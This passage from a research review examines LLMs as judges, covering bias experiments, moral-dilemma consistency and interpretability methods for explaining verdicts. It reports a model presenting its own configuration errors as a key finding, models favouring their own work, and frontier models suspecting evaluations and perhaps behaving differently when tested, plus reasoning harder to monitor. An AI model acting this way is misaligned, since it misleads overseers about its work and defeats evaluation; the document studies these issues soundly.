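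Such a bias can make a judge more consistent, since always adding $5,000 for men is a regular rule. Removing a bias doesn't guarantee better verdicts, as Bertolazzi and colleagues found when they steered Qwen2.5-32B away from belief bias. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) also distinguish less bias from better decisions in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

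### Rating performance with and without a standard

Whether a model rates performance better than people do depends on the information it receives. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate chief executives, job applications, and workers in an online experiment. The model received no data on the executives. The quality of the applications was set in advance, and each worker came with a measured but noisy score.

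The model's ratings of executives resembled those that managers give their staff. On an ordinary 5-point scale, it rated about 60% of the heads of S&P 500 companies as having "met expectations" and gave almost none the lowest rating. When the researchers told it to give a 1 to the worst fifth, a 2 to the next fifth, and so on, it gave a 1 to only 0.2% of the executives and a 2 to 3.4%. When it rated them in groups of five, the share given a 1 rose only to 0.8%.

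It makes sense for a judge who knows little about a case to give a rating close to the average. But this doesn't explain why the model was generous. Its ratings averaged 3.57, while ratings that follow the instructions average 3. Rilke and Sliwka suspect that the model learned this generosity from texts about business leaders, which tend to be positive.

GPT-5-mini did better on applications. It still rated them too highly when it judged them one at a time on the ordinary scale, but when it was given groups of five and told to sort them into fifths, it used each rating about equally often. GPT-5-mini had also written these applications, so they may differ in ways it can easily recognize.

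Only the third experiment compared people and the model on identical cases. Workers had typed the text shown in 100 images, ten on each of ten pages. A rater saw a worker's score on one random page and estimated the percentage correct across all ten pages. The rater also had the workers' average score, 42.5% correct, and the standard deviation, 15.5.

A worker who got 3 out of 10 on one page may just have been unlucky, so the best estimate lies somewhere between 30% and 42.5%:

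estimate = mean + b × (page score − mean), where b = V_true / (V_true + V_luck).

V_true is how much workers really differ, which here is 15.5², or about 240. V_luck is how much a page score varies by chance. For ten images with a 42.5% chance of success on each, it is about 244. So b is roughly 0.5, and the best estimate for this worker is about 36%.

GPT-5-mini's ratings followed this rule almost exactly, with b = 0.525, and it would also give the worker about 36%. The average person would give about 35%, which is nearly as good. But individuals' ratings varied greatly, and the page score and a note about bonuses together explained only 27% of that variation, compared with 99% for the model. The model's ratings were about 9 percentage points closer to the workers' true performance than people's were.

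This advantage comes mostly from noise in people's ratings, and averaging several people's ratings would remove much of it without any model. But averaging would not remove the effect of the bonus. When people knew that their rating determined a worker's pay, they rated the same page score almost 10 points higher, while the model's ratings didn't change. In that case, the model's ratings were 12.6 points closer to the truth than people's.

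Raters who raised a poorly paid worker's bonus may have been acting out of kindness rather than reasoning badly. But their instructions were to estimate performance, and the model did this better. Its lack of concern for the worker helped it here, though Smith would consider that a flaw in a judge.

### Acting and refraining in moral dilemmas

People tend to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from a failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 13 pairs of scenarios from earlier research on people and found that the models show this bias more strongly than people do. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 218 pairs and eight models.

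In one pair of questions, a friend can euthanize a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the model must say whether it would tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to go ahead, and the model must say whether it would stop the friend. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer in pain in the first version and lets the friend euthanize it in the second. A judge who cares only about what happens to the deer should answer "yes" once and "no" once.

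| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

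In each family, the larger model answered "no" both times less often, so the amplified bias may not persist in stronger models. Gemini 2.0 Flash erred in the other direction, with its inconsistent answers usually favoring intervention.

These rates overstate how often the bias appears in ordinary dilemmas. The researchers kept only scenarios in which models playing followers of different ethical theories favored opposite outcomes. Double "no" answers averaged 30% for these scenarios and about 12% for a sample of the excluded ones. No people took this version of the test, so it can't show whether the eight models are more biased than people.

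Refraining also always means answering "no", so a model that generally tends to say "no" would look biased toward inaction even if the difference between acting and refraining had no effect on its answers. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in the second version would distinguish this tendency from a bias toward inaction, because "yes" would then mean doing nothing. Some double "no" answers may also be principled, since someone who thinks the decision belongs to the friend would neither request the killing nor prevent it.

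### Context and point of view

A change in the facts of a dilemma can be a good reason to change a verdict. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested three kinds of change that affect people's moral judgments. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill a gang leader. The researchers spelled out the benefits of breaking the moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims relatives of the person who must decide.

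Most of the 22 models initially preferred to keep the rule. Each kind of change typically made them 5–15 percentage points more likely to break it, and models that were stricter at first shifted about as much as the others. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on the models on average. Among 132 people surveyed, it had the smallest effect, at 8.3 points, compared with 10.5 for vivid suffering and 12.2 for relatives. The human figures come from only 20 scenarios, so their order is less certain than the finding that people shift too.

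A model can agree with people on the original dilemmas and still be swayed by different changes to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human majority in half of the original scenarios, but when the scenarios were changed to involve relatives, the shifts in its judgments had a correlation of only 0.09 with the shifts in people's. OpenHermes, a small older model, matched people in 35% of the original scenarios, but when the suffering was made vivid, its shifts had a correlation of 0.61 with people's.

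The specific correlations are unreliable. If each participant judged one version of each of the 20 scenarios, about 33 people judged each version. The measured human shift in a single scenario could then easily be off by 10 points, about as much as the average shift. With this much noise, even a model that reacted exactly as people do would show a correlation well below 1.

A change in how someone tells a story is harder to justify as a reason for a different verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using both the original posts and altered versions.

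Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the 4–13% range seen when the models were rerun on the same text. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view changed 24.3%. Adding a statement that other people blamed the narrator made the models blame the narrator more. A narrator's claim to have done nothing wrong often had the same effect.

Part of the effect of retelling may come from a change in the standard of judgment. The original posts ask, in the forum's vocabulary, whether the narrator is "the asshole". The retold versions drop that vocabulary, and one ends with "Am I at fault?" A careful judge could answer these questions differently, because someone can be legally or morally in the right and still behave obnoxiously.

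The instructions mattered even more. In a subset of 1,200 cases, two prompts that asked for a fixed label produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time, compared with about 28% expected by chance. When the researchers added a third prompt that asked for free-form advice, only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same. Another model converted that advice into labels, and some of the changes are probably conversion errors, since even two human annotators agreed on only 66.1% of these conversions. Verdicts were least stable in cases where nobody was at fault, and the subset contained as many of these as of any other kind.

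Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to affect models' moral verdicts. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences don't hold up. A comparison with people is only meaningful if the model's preference stays the same despite such changes.

Extra reasoning helps with some of these problems but not all. Lee and colleagues reduced omission bias with prompts that made models consider moral principles before answering, though some models then became too ready to act. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that explicit deliberation made verdicts only slightly more stable. In Sauter and Schirmer's experiment, turning on the models' reasoning made little difference to the effect of context.

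One possible reason is that a principle can resolve the conflict in the deer scenarios. Someone who decides what should happen to the deer can apply that decision to both versions. No such principle determines how much it should matter that a hostage is a relative, so a model that reasons longer may just find better arguments for the same shift.

### Judging one's own work and other people's

Current models still have trouble judging their own work. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its employees' tasks and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of those standards and did worse on open-ended tasks, including those that involve judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much the models it was testing could write, so 22% of runs produced no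 answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The next round included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

A model's preference for its own work could be favoritism, but the model may also apply the same mistaken standard when it writes and when it grades. If its standard for a good chart is to show as much information as possible, it will draw a crowded chart and rate it above a simple one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have the model grade equally crowded charts by other models and by people. If the mistaken standard is the cause, the model would rate those charts highly too, instead of favoring only its own.

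People also react to the supposed source of a text. In *A moral Turing test*, participants often couldn't tell whether a person or a language model had written a moral justification. They agreed more with justifications they believed a person had written, regardless of who had written them. Similarly, LLM judges lower an answer's score because of a note about its author. The participants' agreement could also have influenced their beliefs about authorship, since someone who finds a justification convincing may conclude that a person wrote it.

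### Where models match people and where they differ

JUDGE-BENCH, a 2025 comparison of 11 models with human ratings in 20 datasets, found that agreement varied greatly between tasks. The newer experiments show that the way models differ from humans also varies, so no single figure for agreement summarizes these results.

| Kind of task | Models compared with people | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
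| Estimating performance from a noisy score | Better than individuals, close to the average person when no bonus is at stake | One model and one simple task |
| Recognizing unreliable news sites | Closer to experts than non-experts are | One model and 27 sites, and it rejected many good sites |
| Rating executives without data | Similar generosity and clustering near the middle | No people rated the same executives |
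| Deciding whom to trust | Similar use of competence and integrity, less halo, stronger effects of gender and religion | One model's repeated runs versus many different people |
| Judging whether arguments are valid | Similar belief bias, but some models mostly reject valid arguments instead of accepting invalid ones | Chain of thought greatly reduces the bias |
| Choosing between acting and refraining | Stronger omission bias in the experiment by Cheung and colleagues | Larger models show less of it, and a habit of answering "no" could look the same |
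| Weighing context in moral dilemmas | Shifts in the same direction, but more for stated benefits and less for relatives | Few scenarios and noisy human figures |
| Judging everyday conflicts | Verdicts depend heavily on narration and instructions | No comparison with people |
| Comparing their own work with better human work | Errors in favor of their own work | The cause may be a shared standard |

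## What interpretability can and cannot show about judgment

Comparing verdicts can show that a model and a person disagree, but rarely why. Interpretability researchers look for the reason inside the model. They typically find a representation with a probe, change the verdict by steering or patching, and then trace a circuit and name it. Any of these steps can appear to succeed and still support the wrong conclusion.

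### When the probe does the judging

Suppose a judge model encodes the number of errors in answer A and in answer B but never compares them, because it simply picks the longer answer. A linear probe can learn

score = errors in B − errors in A,

which is positive whenever A has fewer errors. The probe would identify the more accurate answer in every new pair, although the model never made the comparison.

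Shuffling the labels rules out memorization, but not a probe that does part of the task itself. A probe trained on shuffled labels has nothing consistent to learn, so it performs at chance and the real probe looks good by comparison. A more informative control is to train a second probe on a standard that nobody asked the model to apply, such as which answer mentions more places. If the second probe does equally well, the activations contain enough information for a probe to build many comparisons, and the first probe's success at predicting quality is weak evidence that the model judged quality.

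Putting the essay before the rubric provides another control, because the activations at the essay's tokens then can't depend on the rubric. If a probe predicts the grade as well at those tokens as at the end of the prompt, it may be detecting a general impression of the essay rather than the result of applying the rubric.

Probes can also rely on correlates of quality. Mukherjee and Sitaram controlled for nine surface features, but on four benchmarks, removing all nine gave results within half a percentage point of removing length alone. The control on those benchmarks was therefore mostly for length, and a confident tone or specialist vocabulary could still have helped the probe.

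Random controls are useful even when a result looks almost perfect. In reward models, Mukherjee and Sitaram first found a correlation of about 0.97 between components' estimated importance and their causal effects. A null check showed that this was an artifact, and the corrected correlation was 0.32.

### Steering along a path the model doesn't use

An intervention can change a verdict through a part of the model that plays no role in ordinary verdicts. Suppose a model that grades essays gives long ones a 4 and short ones a 3. Its internal state also contains two numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 if the essay's argument is valid and 0 if it isn't, but no later layer uses it. A later layer adds 2b to the rating, but b is 0 for every ordinary essay, so it affects the rating only if something changes it.

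A researcher compares a long, valid essay with a short, invalid one, using the direction u = (1, 1)/√2. The valid essay's state is (1, 0) and the invalid essay's is (0, 0), so their positions along u are 0.71 and 0, and a probe separates them perfectly. The researcher then copies the valid essay's position along u into the run on the invalid essay:

h′ = (0, 0) + 0.71u = (0.5, 0.5).

Because b is now 0.5, the rating rises from 3 to 4, a recovery of 100%. The researcher would conclude that the judge rates essays by validity, when it actually rates them by length.

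*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about such dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions can activate these pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanations still help researchers predict and control the model. Both points apply to this example, since the researcher can control the rating through u but has misidentified what normally determines it.

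Feldhus and colleagues scaled one steering experiment to the natural difference between a good case and a bad one. Gemma-3-12B's rating of the two sentences about the boy and the lake changed from 3 to 4 when they steered by about half to all of that difference, so the change didn't require an extreme push. But an intervention of natural size can still mislead, as the patch in the essay example does.

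A better control is to record the activations in later layers. In ordinary runs b is 0 for both essays, but after the patch it is 0.5. An intervention that imitates normal processing should produce the same later activations that the model produces by itself on a valid essay, as well as the same rating.

### Many circuits for one behavior

Even when every intervention works as intended, several explanations may fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, one of the simplest logical functions, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that each reproduced its behavior perfectly on their own. Each of these circuits could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in an average of 535.8 consistent ways, which gives about 45,500 explanations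 in total.

Some of these explanations differ in the intermediate steps they attribute to the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both algorithms always give the same outputs, but only the first checks whether both inputs are true. In another search, the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interventions had exactly the predicted effects. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

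An LLM judge could raise the same problem. It might add up each answer's scores on three criteria and compare the totals, or it might count the criteria on which each answer scores higher. The two methods agree on most pairs. But if answer A scores 9, 5 and 5 and answer B scores 5, 6 and 6, A has the higher total (19 to 17) while B scores higher on two of the three criteria. Researchers who never test such pairs may accept a proposed circuit that uses the wrong method.

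The counts partly exaggerate the problem, because two circuits can differ by a single neuron. But more than one explanation remained even when only the smallest circuits were considered. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the results don't show how serious the problem is in an LLM judge.

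Researchers can partly check a circuit by tracing it with a second method. Feldhus and colleagues did this for two models and found the same middle-to-late components far more often than chance would predict. In their larger models, the most important connections between components varied with the data used to trace them, but the components themselves stayed largely the same. The researchers think these models send the judgment along several equivalent pathways. If so, the findings identify which components take part more reliably than the steps they carry out.

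A circuit is also only one way to describe a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, mentions work from the 1990s that described a recurrent network as a machine that moves between a limited number of states.

For some purposes, a unique explanation isn't necessary. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small model on a judge's verdicts on adversarial pairs, and it chose the better answer in 46.3% of test pairs. When trained on labels from a probe on the same judge, it reached 78.7%, close to the 82.5% it reached with human labels. The probe was useful whether or not the judge had used the information the probe detected. However, always choosing the shorter answer scores about 80% on this benchmark, so the small model may have learned little more than to prefer shorter answers.

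### Names that claim too much

Feldhus and colleagues call the components shared by the rating and label circuits a "latent evaluator", which adds a claim about what those components do.

Researchers could test whether "evaluator" is the right name by tracing a task that uses the same two formats but needs no evaluation. They could ask the model how many people a text mentions, from 1 to 5, and then whether it mentions more than two. If the circuits for these two questions shared the same components as before, those components would help the model answer questions about a text in general, and the name would be wrong.

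Paraphrasing the instructions changed the circuits little, but renaming the prompt's field labels changed them noticeably. Some components of these circuits therefore seem to depend on the prompt's layout, which has nothing to do with the quality of the text.

### How to show that a judge used a representation

The strongest test would combine interventions with evidence from unaltered runs. Researchers would write pairs of essays that differ only in one flaw in the argument, and ask a judge to rate the argument. Let x be the sound essay, x′ the flawed one, r the judge's suspected representation of soundness, and V the expected rating. The two quantities to compare are

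total effect = V(x) − V(x′)

effect through r = V(x) − V(x with r from x′).

Suppose the sound essay gets 4.2 and the flawed one 2.2, a total effect of 2 points. If the sound essay gets 2.7 once the researchers replace its r with the flawed essay's, the effect through r is 1.5 points, or three quarters of the total. To conclude that the judge used r, the researchers would also need the following results:

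1. They identified r on other essays and fixed it before this test, so they couldn't choose whatever happened to work.
2. After the swap, the later activations resemble those from an ordinary run on the flawed essay, which makes a dormant pathway unlikely.
3. Swapping r between two equally sound essays that differ in length and topic leaves the rating almost unchanged.
4. The swap has little effect when the rubric asks only about spelling.
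5. In unaltered runs, the rating follows r even when r is wrong. If r indicates that a sound but unusual argument is flawed, the judge should give it a low rating.

The fourth result connects the test to judgment, because a verdict should follow the standard. The fifth result matters because no one has intervened on the model, but it isn't sufficient alone. An unusual argument could cause errors in both r and some other representation that determines the rating.

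A judge that passed the test would have used r for this kind of essay and rubric, but it might still rely on length elsewhere. Separate findings about decoding and influence cannot replace the test. Across 39 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the depth at which patching first changed the verdict was almost unrelated to how much a probe improved on that verdict (a correlation of 0.06).

### From short verdicts to frontier models

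Most of these methods work best on short prompts with one-token verdicts. Feldhus and colleagues traced models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Mukherjee and Sitaram read the activations of much larger models too, but intervened only on judge models that fit in their available memory.

Long reasoning makes such experiments harder. If a patch changes one word early in a chain of thought, the model may write a different argument from there on. The clean and corrupted runs then no longer line up token for token, and the patch can affect the verdict through thousands of later tokens. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers acknowledged in late 2025 that most of the field's methods have trouble with the behaviors that matter most today, including those involving long written reasoning. By then the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering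 to more practical problems, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Findings about where verdicts form in ordinary transformers may not carry over to models with new architectures. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, relays a report that OpenAI built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor.

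Leading models also often suspect that someone is testing them. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This could distort experiments on judgment, because two essays that differ in one sentence look like a test. A model might apply the standard researchers seem to want in the experiment and a different one when it grades real students.

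Anthropic has looked for such suspicion inside its models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from automated audits, and a judge scored how far suspicion of a test had shaped the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts were scored as showing that the suspicion affected a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. This is a claim that the models used the suspicion, and it rests partly on another judge's verdict. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. For essay grading, researchers could place the same essays in a realistic school setting and in an obvious test, then check whether both the ratings and the effect through r stay the same.

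### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in plain language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to do this. The first model turns an activation h into a short text z, and the second has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimizes the average of

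‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt activation. The finished systems recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't directly check whether a text describes it correctly. Instead, they score the text by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. But the model that writes the text and the one that reads it could score well by using a private code in which "a story about a king" stands for a long essay. To keep the texts readable, the researchers start training with ordinary summaries and penalize large departures from the starting model's way of writing.

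The descriptions still contain made-up claims. Given a text about a dynasty, for example, the system may name a king the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighboring tokens are more likely to be true.

Editing a description of a model's activations can test whether the description is related to the model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. When the steering was strong enough, this worked about half the time, and the new line usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

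A description of an LLM judge's internal state might read "this answer is weak because it cites no sources". That would be a good hypothesis to check with the test of use, but it could not replace the test. The system that writes the description starts as a copy of the judge, so it may write what a judge would plausibly think, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition by saying it carried the one. To check for this, researchers could change only the judge's internal state, for instance by steering it toward a favorable verdict, while keeping the answer the same. If the description did not change, it would not be based on that state.

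Another tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely toward work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Translating activations into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors that build on such tools, but the team doesn't think the tools are reliable enough to be the main line of defense. The need for them is growing because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

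### People are harder to examine

Researchers can examine a downloadable model in ways that nobody can examine a human judge. They can record every activation, change a single number and rerun the model on the same essay from the same starting point. A typical brain scan tracks blood flow, averaged over many thousands of neurons and several seconds, and a teacher who grades an essay twice may remember the first grade.

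Internal flaws are much easier to find in models than in people. If researchers find a direction in an LLM judge's activations that represents essay length, they haven't shown that teachers judge differently, because no one can search a teacher's brain for the same thing. To find out whether teachers favor long essays, researchers have to give them essays of different lengths to grade. For a fair comparison, they would give the model the same essays, compare its grades with the teachers', and then use the internal evidence to explain the model's grades.

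It is also unfair to compare a model's mechanism with a person's own account of how they judge, because that account may leave out the influence of position or length, as the shoppers' explanations did. Several mental processes can fit a teacher's grades, just as several circuits can fit a model's verdicts, so the same doubt about whether the model uses validity applies to the teacher. If a model passed the five checks, the evidence that it used a particular representation would be better than any comparable evidence about a person.

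### Grounding and responsibility

Some questions about judgment depend on more than the judge's internal state. One is whether a representation is connected to what it is about, which is called grounding. Suppose two identical copies of a model rate a restaurant from the same reviews. In one case customers wrote the reviews, and in the other a company invented both the reviews and the restaurant. Every activation is the same, but only the first rating is about a real place. A person who read the reviews could also form the same judgment whether or not the restaurant existed.

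Telling these cases apart requires checking where the text came from. Internal measurements can still help with related questions, such as whether the model revises its verdict when a photograph contradicts a review. They can't settle whether a model that has never tasted anything understands "too salty". A direction in the model's activations that predicts people's complaints about salt would show that the model encodes how "salty" relates to food and to other words. Whether understanding also requires tasting is a philosophical question about what "understanding" means.

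Responsibility also depends on facts outside the model. A model could have the same activations when it grades an essay in a trial run and in a real exam, but only the exam grade can lose a student a place at university. Responsibility for a wrong grade depends on who chose the model, who could have checked its work and whether the student can appeal.

Evidence about a model's internal workings can help establish who is responsible for its judgments, but it can't settle the question alone. If a bank's own tests showed that its model lends more to men because of an internal representation of gender, the bank could not claim ignorance. But the tests wouldn't establish what the bank owed its applicants, which depends on legal and moral standards.
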